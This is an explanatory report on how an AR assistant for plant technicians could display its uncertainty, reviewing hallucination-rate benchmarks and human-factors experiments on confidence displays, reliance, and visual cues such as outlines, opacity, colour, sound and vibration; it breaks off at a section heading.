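Leading models differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and engineering. Its "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted),

so it covers only questions that the model did not get right, and gives the share on which it answered wrongly instead of partly or not at all. At their highest effort settings, GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 59% and GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 11% and Gemini 4 Argon 4%.

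These rates can change quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's previous model. The 51% is not strictly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because in October the firm removed benchmark questions that had become too easy.

The benchmark's other scores can be used to work out the share of all answers that are wrong, which differs from this rate. Claude Fable 5.1 gets 68% of the questions right and has a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 46, so it gets about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its rate of 11% imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gives a partial answer or none to the remaining 37%. Leaving out partial answers and refusals, Carbon's answers are right about 93% of the time and Fable's about 76%. When a model is willing to decline, the fact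 that it answered is evidence that the answer is right.

Those questions test memory and contain no images. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge classified the errors, and a second AI judge put the perceptual share at 72%. This share depends on the choice of questions. Kelly and colleagues chose ones that some model had already failed, and 58% of them included images. *HumanSightBench* (2026), with 2,876 short visual questions that are easy for people, also finds consistent weaknesses.

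The best models now make few such errors. The top five in *Humanity's First Exam* were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. But more reasoning does little to remove the remaining visual errors. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, the share of question groups it answered correctly every time rose from 55% to 98% in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 67% to 70% in vision. Thinking longer about a blurred tag would therefore use time and battery for little gain.

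Reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills, though it is among the easiest for people. If the assistant is unsure what the tag says, the technician standing in front of it can probably read it faster.

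## Does showing confidence help people rely on a system correctly?

A sound confidence estimate of "62%" beside the reading of the half-painted tag is useful only if it makes the technician check that tag more carefully than one marked "97%". The goal is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A display can fail by making people accept bad advice or reject good advice. Most of the evidence comes from ordinary screens and cockpit instruments, not overlays.

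### The icing experiment

The best-known success is an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Their decision aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice building up on an aircraft. Two groups of 15 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. One group knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence. Taylor (2022), in *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, describes this display as showing both the current level and how it had changed over time.

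The pilots who received updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and were better at estimating the aid's accuracy.

A changing confidence score can show people which advice to doubt, as a flag on a single arrow does. The finding about reversals is the most relevant to wrong advice, but it measures how readily pilots abandoned a failing response, not how readily they refused bad advice at the start. They could abandon it because they could tell from the aircraft's behaviour that it was failing. A technician who closes the wrong valve may not find out until the pump is damaged.

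### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) reproduced only half of this success. They paid 72 online workers to predict whether people in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases, each worker did 40 more, in which they made a prediction, chose between their own answer and the model's, and then learned the correct answer. Half of the workers saw a confidence score, worded as how many times out of ten the model is right about similar people. The researchers had checked that the scores were calibrated.

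Workers who didn't see the model's confidence score switched to its answer about equally often, whatever its confidence level. Those who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80%. The score helped workers rely on the model when it was more likely to be right, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The workers were right 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time. The model did better at every level of confidence. Cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, so workers gained nothing by using their own answers instead. When the model was confident, the workers mostly agreed with it already.

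A little algebra shows how much a score can add. Let p be the share of cases at each confidence level, a the system's accuracy at that level and h the person's. Someone who always picks the better source at each level is right with probability

Σ p × max(a, h).

If a is higher than h at every level, this is the system's own accuracy, and even a perfect display cannot raise it.

If an assistant reads 95% of 80 clean valve tags and 60% of 20 partly painted ones correctly, a technician who always follows it gets 88 correct readings out of 100. A technician who can read only 55% of the painted tags correctly should still always follow it. But if the technician can scrape off the paint and then read 95% of those tags correctly, a score that identifies the painted tags raises the total to 95. The score helps here because the technician can get evidence that the camera lacks.

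That evidence has to correct the system's actual mistakes. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy hid marital status from the model in some versions of the task and told the workers about their advantage. It made no significant difference, but the model was still right 83% of the time without that fact, compared with 84% with it, so there was little for the workers to correct. (With only nine people in each version, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.)

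Detection theory treats the same problem in terms of sensitivity, written d′, which measures how well a person or a device distinguishes a signal from noise. A d′ of zero is guessing. If a person and an aid make independent errors, the best they can achieve together is

d′(together) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²).

Two equal partners who each have a d′ of 1 reach 1.41 together, a gain of 41%. An aid half as sensitive as the person adds only 12%. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) likewise finds that the gain is largest when the partners are about equally good. It also finds that people who trust a weak aid too much can do worse than they would alone, while those who trust it too little lose almost nothing. When the aid is three times as sensitive as the person, trusting it too little becomes the harmful mistake. The partners in the income task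 were fairly equal, but their errors were far from independent.

### Doubt in a language model's answer

A language model's answer can contain several claims, so designers can mark doubt on the whole answer or on parts of it. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three versions with 192 people. Each person judged eight difficult medical questions with the help of prewritten answers from a small OpenAI model, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

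| Where doubt was marked | Agreed with the model | Final answer correct | Confidence in own answer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 67.4% | 65.7% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer, with a bar | 65.7% | 61.7% | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step, in a diagram | 66.9% | 64.6% | 3.96 |
| Each word, with red shading | 73.0% | 64.8% | 4.16 |

None of the formats significantly changed the accuracy of people's answers. Marking individual words made people agree with the model more, perhaps because the unshaded words looked verified. Marking the whole answer or each step made people less sure of their own answers.

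The diagram of reasoning steps also reduced checking. People who saw it opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any marks, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer's reliability without consulting other sources. But accuracy did not improve, so the diagram may only have felt like a substitute for checking.

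The researchers did not select the model's confidence scores for quality, and they warn that such scores are often too high on wrong answers. The experiment is therefore a fair test of common methods, but it shows little about what calibrated scores could do.

People can also rely on a system too little. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 37.0% of the time unaided and 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer. They knew the AI's past accuracy was about 76%, so they would probably have done much better by copying its answers. Adding explanations made participants more confident but not more accurate (48.8%).

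Explaining an AI's uncertainty may not help either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of an AI's uncertainty with explanations of its verdict and with no explanation. People in all three groups were about equally confident in their decisions and reported relying on the AI to about the same extent.

Reported reliance is weak evidence. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, a review of six studies by Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), found that when people reported less trust, their behaviour did not reliably change to match. None of the studies formally tested whether people's trust matched the system's performance.

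### Numbers, words and grades

People can use a calibrated number to judge how often to expect an error, but they still have to work out what to do about it. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each. An aid then rated the chance of a hidden target at 25%, 50% or 75%, and those ratings were exactly right on average. The students decided whether there was a target and learned whether they were correct.

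With the clearer images, they reported a target in 34%, 52% and 77% of cases respectively, almost matching the aid's numbers. They would have done better to report a target every time the aid's rating was 75%. That would have made them right 75% of the time, whereas their averages imply that they were right about 70% of the time. Agreeing with a 75% rating only three times out of four may look like ideal calibration, but it lowers accuracy unless people's own evidence is strong enough to pick out the exceptions.

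The effect of a verbal hedge depends on its wording. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. A hedge can also make advice sound less confident without changing how well people use it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) tested advice about moves on a board. Decisions with hedged advice were about as good as those in a condition with a visible board, but people rated the hedged advice about 25 points less confident.

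Graded warnings sort uncertainty into a few levels, such as low, medium and high. Reyes, Massoumi and colleagues (2026), in *Shades of Uncertainty*, cite a study in which such levels improved people's reliance on college admissions forecasts. In their own study, 37 members of the public and ten experts saw predictions about Alzheimer's disease, with uncertainty marked either on a continuous scale or only as present or absent. The continuous scale helped people recognise the model's limitations, while the present-or-absent marks made them more confident in the moment.

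None of these experiments compared a number, a phrase and a grade on the same task, so they do not show how the three formats rank. A grade has a practical advantage for the technician because each level can correspond to an action, such as reading the tag or phoning the control room. But it hides differences within a level, and someone has to choose where each level begins.

### When a high score is wrong

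A high score can also lead people to report targets that aren't there. When a clear image contained no target, Spain and Bliss's students wrongly reported one 36% of the time without the aid and 63% of the time when the aid rated a target 75% likely. With poorer images, the figures were 57% and 81%.

Some increase is reasonable, since people should be readier to report a target when they know that most images contain one. The number was also accurate, because one in four such images was empty. An overconfident score would cause the same kind of error without that justification.

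The aid's reputation added to the effect. Some students thought they were using an advanced expert system and others an obsolete one, but both aids gave the same ratings. When the images were poor and the rating was 75%, students reported targets in 20.3 of 24 images with the "expert" aid, compared with 17.8 with the "novice" aid. A polished product could presumably gain unearned trust in the same way.

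*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that the AI's certainty affected people's confidence more than the correctness of its advice did.

A bad confidence score can be worse than none because it can lead people to check the wrong items. In the earlier example of 100 tag readings, 24 were wrong, 18 of them among the 50 with confidence below 95%. If the technician has time to check only half of the tags, checking 50 at random would catch 12 errors on average, while checking the 50 low-confidence ones would catch 18. If a new typeface reversed the pattern, so that 18 of the errors had a confidence of 95%, checking the 50 low-confidence tags would catch only six.

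### Time to use the score

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) gives a simple example of how choosing can backfire. An aid is right 70% of the time and a person 60%. The person considers the aid's advice, accepts it half of the time and otherwise solves the problem in whatever time is left, which lowers their own accuracy to 40%. Together they are right

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%

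of the time, which is worse than either alone.

Even a good confidence score might not help people who have too little time to work out their own answer. Suppose the score sorts the advice so well that the half they accept is right 95% of the time and the half they reject is right only 45% of the time. If their own hurried answers are right on 40% of the rejected half, their overall accuracy is 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 40% = 67.5%, slightly below the 70% they would get by always accepting the advice. With enough time to be right on 60% of the rejected half, they would reach 77.5%, so most of the score's value depends on having that time.

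*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review, finds that people become complacent about automation when manual tasks compete with it for their attention. A technician using a wrench with both hands is in this situation.

A score that changes too quickly is also hard to use. Taylor's team built a virtual-reality mock-up of a fighter pilot's HMD for aircraft in which software flies the dogfight. The display included the estimated chance of winning within 30 seconds. The software reassessed the fight several times a second, and the team concluded that they had to slow the display to a speed people could follow. They also found the estimate hard to compute and judged that it would have to be reliable to be useful.

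### Cues triggered by misplaced reliance

A system could intervene only when someone seems to be relying on it wrongly, instead of showing confidence all the time. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested this with a simulated drone that looked for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants either accepted the drone's automatic inspection or examined the road image themselves. A gauge always showed how reliable the automatic inspection was. The inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but after the sixth checkpoint a storm reduced this to 50%, while people's own accuracy stayed above 80%.

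The software counted a choice as over-trust if the participant chose the automatic inspection when a person would do better. If this happened at the current checkpoint and at least one of the previous two, participants in four of the five groups received a cue immediately after choosing. The fifth group had only the gauge.

| Cue | Inspected manually, good weather | Inspected manually, storm | Correct, storm |
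|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

All four groups with cues significantly changed their behaviour, but the group with only the gauge did not, even with thunder playing and the gauge showing the drop. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", worked best. Okamura and Yamada think this was because it referred to the choice itself, not only to danger.

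The differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant, but they are about as large as the change in behaviour should produce. If manual inspections in the storm were right 88% of the time and automatic ones 50%, inspecting 22% manually would give 58% accuracy and inspecting 63% manually would give 74%. The gain is probably real, and the experiment was too small to confirm it. Another weakness is that the analysis excluded 78 of the original 194 participants because they flew the drone off course.

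Lack of feedback may explain why the gauge failed. Participants saw what the drone reported but never learned whether it was right, so they had little chance to connect a low reading with mistakes. The census workers and the radar students got feedback on every case, and their behaviour did follow the scores. Their tasks were also different, though, so feedback may not be the whole reason.

The method also requires the system to detect when the person would do better than it would. Okamura and Yamada could build this in because they controlled the drone's reliability. An assistant that misreads a tag with high confidence would not detect over-trust, so it would give no cue just when the technician most needed one.

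Later methods try to predict a cue's effect before showing it. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes one, Pred-RC, which compares how likely a person is to rely on the system with and without confidence information. The paper also notes that constantly monitoring such information can add to workload.

### Why people stop heeding warnings

Each unnecessary warning makes the technician check for a problem that isn't there. After enough of these checks, skipping them seems like a sensible way to save time, and the technician may not find out that a skipped warning was correct until something goes wrong.

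The number of unnecessary warnings depends on how readily the system warns. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 arrows are wrong. A sensitive setting flags 45 of the wrong arrows but also 190 of the 950 right ones, so 19% of its 235 warnings are correct. A stricter setting flags 30 wrong arrows and 19 right ones, so 61% of its 49 warnings are correct.

If the technician checked every warning, they would catch 45 mistakes with the sensitive setting and 30 with the stricter one. But if they came to check warnings about as often as the warnings turn out to be correct, much as the radar students matched their answers to the aid's ratings, they would catch about nine mistakes with the sensitive setting and about 18 with the stricter one. Real technicians may not follow that rule exactly, but the more their response depends on past experience with the warnings, the more a designer can gain by leaving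 out the weakest ones.

The pilots who tried Taylor's mock-up wanted something similar. They found it useful to see whether the software judged the aircraft to be in an attacking, neutral or defensive position, but some asked to see this judgement only when the aircraft was on the defensive.

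## How should doubt be drawn in the overlay?

The confidence displays in those experiments were mostly numbers, bars or phrases beside the advice. An overlay can also show doubt on the object itself, for example by outlining both handwheels instead of writing "62%" next to one of them. *Augmented Reality Displays for Communicating Uncertainty Information in Automated Driving* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2018) cites an experiment on identifying targets in combat that suggests this may help. People relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined the aid's reliability with the target's identity than when it showed the two separately.

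A mark on the scene can hide evidence, and a form that suits one kind of doubt can misrepresent another. The table compares the main options. Its entries for speed and misreading rest partly on judgement, because few experiments have measured either.

| Form | Doubt it suits | What it covers | How fast to read | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region sized to the error | position | little, if drawn as an outline | a glance | every spot inside is equally good |
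| Several marked candidates | identity | the edge of each object | a glance for two or three | any of them will do |
| Opacity | degree of doubt | less than any other graded mark | a glance, but small steps are hard to see | the object is far away or the room is bright |
| Blur | vague doubt about position | the blurred area | a glance | a dirty lens or poor focus |
| Colour | degree of doubt | no more than the arrow already does | a glance | danger or urgency |
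| Gauge | overall reliability, or age | a corner of the display | a look away from the object | battery level or progress |
| Short text | any, including the reason | whatever is behind the words | slower than a shape | a question taken as an order |
| Sound | a sudden change | nothing visible, but it can mask other sounds | immediate for a tone, slower for speech | an alarm from the machinery |
| Touch | direction, or a sudden change | nothing visible | about a second for a moving pattern | an ordinary notification |

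### A region the size of the error

When the doubt is about position, engineers can calculate how large to draw it. Suppose the arrow's errors follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, σ, horizontally and vertically. The chance that the correct position lies within a distance r of the arrow is then

1 − e^(−r²/2σ²).

A circle with a radius of σ contains the correct position only 39% of the time. For 95%, the radius must be about 2.45σ. The usual 1.96σ applies to errors along a single line, and a circle with that radius would contain the correct position only 85% of the time. If the errors are larger in one direction, the circle becomes an ellipse.

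If σ is one degree, or 3.5 cm at two metres, the 95% circle has a radius of about 8.5 cm. When the centres of two handwheels are 7 cm apart, a circle centred on one also contains the other's centre, so the technician can see that the overlay's position does not establish which wheel is meant. If σ is 0.3 degrees, the radius is 2.6 cm and the circle contains only one wheel's centre.

The circle shows only the error that the software has allowed for. If the headset has locked on to the wrong part of the pipework, it may draw a small circle in the wrong place. Wearers may also treat the edge as a hard limit, although the correct position will be outside it one time in 20.

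### Drilling with the error in view

*Visualizing Uncertainty in Image-Guided Surgery* (2025), a review, describes AR as one of the less conventional ways to show uncertainty in surgery. The most direct test of such displays is *Visualization of Tracking Uncertainty in AR-based Surgical Guidance* (Acherki, Nigay and colleagues, 2026), which compared four ways to show the error in tracking a surgical instrument: a cone, a circle, a gauge and a colour. Twenty-four people who were not professional surgeons did a drilling task, followed by four who were. Showing the uncertainty improved drilling accuracy by 24% but increased the time taken by 76%. It also raised participants' confidence and trust in the system. They preferred the cone and the circle.

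Preference is a poor guide to which display works best, as the same team found in an earlier experiment. In *An Evaluation of Spatial Anchoring to position AR Guidance in Arthroscopic Surgery*, Acherki, Nigay and colleagues (2025) asked six surgeons to follow a 3D path attached either to the patient or to the surgical tool. The surgeons were more precise when the path was attached to the tool but preferred it attached to the patient.

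The gain in accuracy has at least two possible explanations. The displays may have shown people when the tracking was poor, so that they could wait or reposition the instrument. Or seeing the error may simply have made them slow down and take more care. If the second explanation accounts for most of the gain, telling people to take their time might work just as well. Testing a group without the display but with the same extra time would help separate the two.

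Whether the exchange is worth making depends on the room for error. Suppose a drill's sideways error has a standard deviation of 2 mm, and the 24% improvement reduces it to 1.52 mm. If a nerve lies 4 mm to one side, the chance of hitting it falls from 2.3% to 0.4%. If the nerve is only 1 mm away, the chance falls from 31% to 26%, which is still far too high to drill. If it is 10 mm away, the risk is practically zero either way.

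In the 4 mm case, if each hole takes a minute without the display, the display adds 46 seconds per hole. Over 1,000 holes it prevents about 18 injuries, or one for roughly every 40 minutes of extra drilling. Most patients would accept the extra time for that benefit. The technician would gain almost nothing from the same improvement in accuracy if an arrow a few millimetres off is still on the right handwheel, and the extra time could matter a good deal while the pump is leaking.

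Whether the greater trust was warranted is less clear. Some increase was reasonable, because people drilled more accurately with the displays. But drawing the error does not improve the tracking, and trust should fall when the drawn error grows. An increase in average trust does not show that people adjusted in this way. A circle half the proper size would probably look more reassuring, though it would deserve less trust. To judge the display, engineers would have to check that a 95% circle contains the correct position 95% of the time, and that people act more cautiously when the circle is large.

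Lower trust can also be a good result. In a 2013 experiment, drivers who saw an automated car's certainty as a row of seven bars took over control faster than drivers without the bars, according to Kunze and colleagues. Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) point out in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* that the drivers who saw the bars also trusted the automation less.

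### Marking both valves

A designer might keep the technician's arrow on one valve and change only its appearance when the assistant is unsure. Pankratz, Dippon and colleagues tested this in a 2013 pilot study, reported in *User Awareness of Tracking Uncertainties in AR Navigation Scenarios*. Eight people followed AR directions to doors and hallways in a virtual copy of their university. With a medium tracking error, the directions led to a point between two targets, and with a large one they led to the target next to the right one. As the error grew, the arrows turned from green to red, and their heads flattened and then inverted. Participants could name up to three targets in order of certainty, so those who noticed the uncertainty could give alternatives.

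Most participants reported going by where the cue was rather than what it looked like, and when the error was large, most named only one target. The error display did not significantly increase how often participants named the right target (p = 0.08), though a benefit could easily go undetected in a sample of eight. The two people who paid close attention to the cue's appearance did much better with the error display than without it.

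Participants found a cartoon guide the most helpful of the four designs because it was the only one that indicated a range of targets. Pankratz and colleagues conclude that the display must change enough that the user sees several possible targets. Coloring the arrow on valve 13 red does not do this, because the arrow still points to a single valve. Their conclusion fits the search experiments, in which people followed the arrow and the minimap about equally blindly because both gave a single location.

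In *Uncertain Pointer*, Tsai, Tacconi and colleagues (2026) studied how to mark several candidates. They started with a wearer who asks "What does that sign say?" in front of a group of signs, where the doubt is about which sign the person means. The display has much the same job when the assistant can't tell 12 from 13. They collected 220 ways of marking an object from 120 papers and combined the most common elements into 25 designs. Some designs mark one object, some mark several as equals, and some grade several by likelihood. The mark can go beside the object, on it or around its edge, or fill it.

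In the first experiment, 60 people watched videos that imitated the view through AR glasses and counted the marked objects. When only one object was marked, they preferred an outline. They liked marks on the object and filled objects least, and rated these as hiding the most. Yet about 65% of the techniques in the earlier papers were of those two kinds.

When several objects were marked, people preferred marks in different colours to text labels. Colours also let the wearer refer to each object easily, such as "the pink one". But people counted faster, and probably a little more accurately, when all the marks looked the same. Outlines were still the favourite overall, but got lower ratings when the objects were nearby and close together, as the two handwheels are. Thin outlines with a visible gap between them might reduce this problem.

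### Showing which candidate is more likely

The assistant may need to show that it considers 12 twice as likely as 13. In the second experiment, 40 other people saw three to five marked objects, with each object's likelihood shown by a percentage in text or by the size, colour or opacity of its mark. They counted the objects and clicked on the most and least likely ones.

Text worked best, followed by size, colour and opacity. When people looked for the least likely candidate, text outperformed opacity by 1.87 standard deviations, a very large difference. The four forms did not differ significantly when people looked for the most likely one. With opacity, people overlooked or misjudged the faintest marks. On the pipework, the fainter mark would be the one on valve 13, and a technician who overlooked it would not know there was any doubt.

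Opacity did leave the objects easiest to see, while people rated text and size as hiding them the most. One participant found percentages "easy to understand but distracting". A designer therefore has to choose between a clear mark and a clear view of the tag. With only two candidates, equal outlines may be the best compromise, since the technician has to read both tags anyway.

Both experiments used videos on an ordinary screen, and nobody had to choose an object and act on the choice, so the results show which marks people can read but not whether those marks prevent mistakes. The videos also kept all the candidates in view, but they may not all fit in a headset's narrow field of view. If valve 13 is outside it, the technician sees a single outline around valve 12 and no sign of doubt. The display would need a small "1 of 2" or a pointer at the edge to show that there is another candidate.

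Percentages can also mislead people who read them correctly, because their effect depends on how well the wearer can see. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano asked people in virtual reality to decide from camouflage patterns whether an approaching soldier was friend or enemy, while an overlay showed an AI's uncertain assessment. People seemed to rely on the overlay more when the soldier was far away and hard to make out.

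That is sensible if the AI has other sources of information, as Gardony and colleagues imagined. But the glasses film the tag from almost exactly where the technician is standing. When the tag is too far away for the technician to read, the camera probably cannot read it well either, so the technician would rely on the assistant most when its reading was least reliable.

### Why a faint arrow is ambiguous

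On a see-through display, fading has a further problem that an ordinary screen does not reveal. The display can only add light to the scene, so an arrow's visibility depends on what is behind it. If the background sends brightness B to the eye and the display adds D, the arrow is brighter than its surroundings by a factor of

(B + D) / B = 1 + D/B.

In front of a dark pipe with a brightness of 100, an arrow that adds 300 units of brightness at full strength is four times as bright as the pipe. If the assistant fades the arrow to half strength to show doubt, it is still 2.5 times as bright as the pipe. In front of a sunlit wall with a brightness of 3,000, the full-strength arrow is only 1.1 times as bright as the wall. The full-strength arrow on the wall therefore looks much fainter than the half-strength arrow on the pipe, even though only the half-strength arrow is meant to show doubt.

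The software could measure the background and compensate, but only partly. To stand out as well on the wall as on the pipe, the arrow would need 9,000 units, 30 times its full strength. Some glasses darken their lenses instead. Tsai and colleagues list devices that can block 80% to 100% of the light. With 84% blocked, the arrow on the wall would be about 1.6 times as bright as its surroundings, but the technician would have to read the tag through a dark lens.

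People may also take a pale arrow to be farther away than it is, because haze makes distant things look pale. A small arrow could likewise mean either low confidence or a distant valve. Tsai and colleagues suggest larger steps between sizes when objects are at very different distances. They expect text and size to have an even greater advantage over colour and opacity in bright surroundings.

Opacity may work better in large overlays, where a change is easier to see than in a small arrow. Earlier driving research found that people preferred opacity to size, which Tsai and colleagues attribute to the large areas of road that those overlays covered. But fading can make even a large overlay harder to understand. Colley and colleagues showed 280 people videos of an automated car that drew the predicted paths of the vehicles around it. People understood the system less well when the paths faded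 as the prediction became less certain than when the paths did not fade.

There is even less reason to use blur. A see-through display can blur the arrow but not the valve, and the wearer may blame a blurred arrow on a dirty lens. Colley and colleagues left blur out of their experiment so that people would not mistake it for immature technology. Tsai and colleagues also left it out, partly because blurring the less likely objects would hide the right one whenever the system ranked it too low. That would be especially bad for the technician, who needs to read the tag on the less likely valve to catch the mistake.

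### Does red mean doubtful or urgent?

Colour is the usual recommendation for cars, largely because of an experiment by Kunze and colleagues. They drew overlays on a picture of a road and varied one of 11 visual properties at a time, such as size, hue or sharpness. Forty-six drivers each ranked three versions of every overlay and then rated its suitability from 0 to 100. Half judged overlays about steering, and the rest judged overlays about braking and acceleration.

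The sorting score is the share of the three possible pairs that a person put in a given order, from 1 if all three pairs matched it to 0 if the person exactly reversed it. Kunze and colleagues scored each property in both directions, and the averages here are for whichever direction scored higher. An average near 0.5 therefore shows no agreement about direction. These four properties got the highest ratings:

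| Property | Sorting, steering | Sorting, braking | Rating, steering | Rating, braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue (blue, purple, red) | 0.96 | 0.99 | 83 | 79 |
| Transparency | 0.91 | 0.87 | 68 | 59 |
| Flashing rate | 0.90 | 0.90 | 66 | 59 |
| Saturation | 0.96 | 0.93 | 65 | 58 |

Grain, the coarseness of a pattern, scored only 0.52 for braking. Its standard deviation was 0.49, almost the largest possible, so nearly everyone must have ordered the three versions with perfect consistency, about half in one direction and half in the other. A designer who tried such a mark on a few colleagues might find that each thought its meaning was obvious.

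In the sorting task, though, Kunze and colleagues asked people to sort by urgency instead of uncertainty, because people in pilot studies had struggled with the ideas of uncertainty and reliability. For size, lightness, saturation and sharpness, people chose the opposite order from the one found in research on maps. For example, a fuzzy edge on a map suggests doubtful data, but in the car people treated the sharp edge as more urgent.

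Conveying urgency may be right for a driver who might have to take over from a car whose system is uncertain, but it could mislead the technician. A red arrow meant to show that the assistant may have misread a tag could look like an order to close the valve immediately. Blue light also looks different over a yellow pipe, and many plants already colour-code their pipes by contents.

This experiment measured sorting and preference on a monitor and did not test driving. People also saw the three levels side by side, while a driver would see one at a time and have to remember what purple meant. Sorting times did not differ significantly overall across the 11 properties, so the experiment does not show that hue is the fastest to read.

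Its result does not necessarily conflict with the middling performance of colour in *Uncertain Pointer*, because the two experiments varied colour in different ways. Tsai and colleagues made one colour lighter and less saturated, while Kunze and colleagues changed the hue. The later driving study by Colley and colleagues does not settle how well colour works. Their first experiment found no clear winner among 12 designs, and none was significantly better than showing no paths at all, although their abstract describes colour as the best way to convey uncertainty. They chose coloured lines for their second experiment partly because of the earlier work by Kunze's team.

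In that second experiment, the software computed six possible futures for each nearby vehicle, but the display drew only the most likely one to avoid clutter. Colour can show that this path is doubtful but not where else the vehicle might go. Similarly, an orange arrow on valve 12 would signal doubt without directing the technician to valve 13.

### Gauges, sounds and vibrations

A gauge at the edge of the display leaves the valve uncovered, but the technician has to look away to read it. It also shows a single level of uncertainty without the reason for it, and in the drone experiment a gauge alone did not change people's behaviour. Kunze's dissertation compares a visual display of an automated car's uncertainty with one that drivers could notice without looking straight at it. The second took less effort to monitor and kept the benefits for driving and trust. In related work, the team used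 a strip of light and a seat that vibrated only at the highest level of uncertainty.

Sound and touch don't block the view and can reach someone who is looking elsewhere. In *Communication of Uncertainty Information in Cooperative, Automated Driving* (2023), 34 people in a virtual-reality driving simulator received the car's confidence level by sight, sound or vibration. Sound and vibration improved their ratings of trust, safety and overall experience. People also spent less time on a secondary task when the car communicated its confidence in critical situations, which is better evidence of an effect than the ratings.

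Touch can even show a range of possible locations. *Feeling Uncertain* (2020) describes a belt with 16 small motors that vibrates on the side from which another vehicle is approaching, more strongly as a collision gets closer. When the car's sensors cannot tell which lane the vehicle is in, the vibration sweeps back and forth across the possible directions once a second. Fourteen drivers in a simulator understood the signal and used it when they needed it.

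The researchers decided against running several motors at once because people can feel neighbouring vibrations as a single stronger one, so a wider region would have felt like a more urgent warning. The sweep avoids this but takes time to feel, and a belt could not distinguish two handwheels seven centimetres apart anyway. In a plant room, where there may be noise and vibrating tools, touch is probably most useful for a single message, such as a warning that the assistant has just changed its answer about a valve the technician is about to turn.

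### Four versions of the technician's arrow

These findings suggest a different drawing for each of the four doubts about the valve. Nobody has tested these drawings as a set, and most of the evidence for them comes from monitors and simulators. The plain green arrow is for when the assistant has no particular doubt.

If paint hides part of the tag, the assistant cannot identify valve 12. It should replace the arrow with matching thin outlines around both handwheels, leave the tags uncovered, and show the words "Find 12" in a fixed spot. Because the outlines don't single out one valve, the technician's natural next step is to read the tags. If the words were "Close valve" instead, the two outlines could look like an instruction to close both.

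If the tag is clear but the tracking is poor, the assistant can read the valve's number but may draw the overlay in the wrong place. It should draw one region, sized to the tracking error and large enough to be seen as an area rather than a target, and show "Valve 12" in a fixed spot. The arrow can return when the error is small enough for the region to contain only one wheel. The region should not appear and disappear with every turn of the head, since that would draw attention to the display when the technician is trying to look past it.

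The overlay should express doubt about its advice in words, because this kind of doubt has no location to mark. If the assistant has correctly identified valve 12 but is unsure whether it should be closed, the arrow on the valve can stay solid, since fading or recolouring it would cast doubt on the identification. The overlay should replace the instruction "Close" with a short question, "Is the pump stopped?" The question takes longer to read than a shape, but no shape could convey it.

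A gauge is a reasonable way to show doubt about whether information is current, since age is a single quantity that grows steadily. A small ring beside the arrow could empty as the assistant's last view of the panel gets older. The time of that view, such as "10:42", should appear next to the ring so that users don't mistake it for a battery or a countdown. A new view of the panel would refill the ring, but the ring should refer only to what the camera can check, because a new picture of valve 12 doesn't make an old piping diagram more current.

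The assistant will often have more than one doubt at once, and drawing them all would cover the valve with outlines, regions and words. Kunze's dissertation warns that workload is a particular concern when a display shows separate uncertainties for separate functions. The assistant should therefore draw the doubt that would be most useful to check, and draw the next one only after the technician has dealt with the first. It should keep the arrow and the word "Close" off the display while any serious doubt remains, so that a technician who has just confirmed the tag does not take the confirmation as permission to turn the wheel.

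## When should the assistant show nothing?

Withholding means removing guidance, or never showing it, because it is too doubtful to be useful. The technician can use two outlined handwheels or a question about the pump. But if steam hides both tags and any identification would be a guess, a mark on the pipework may do more harm than an empty display. How much doubt is too much depends on how serious a mistake would be and how people respond to the mark.

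### A threshold for showing a cue

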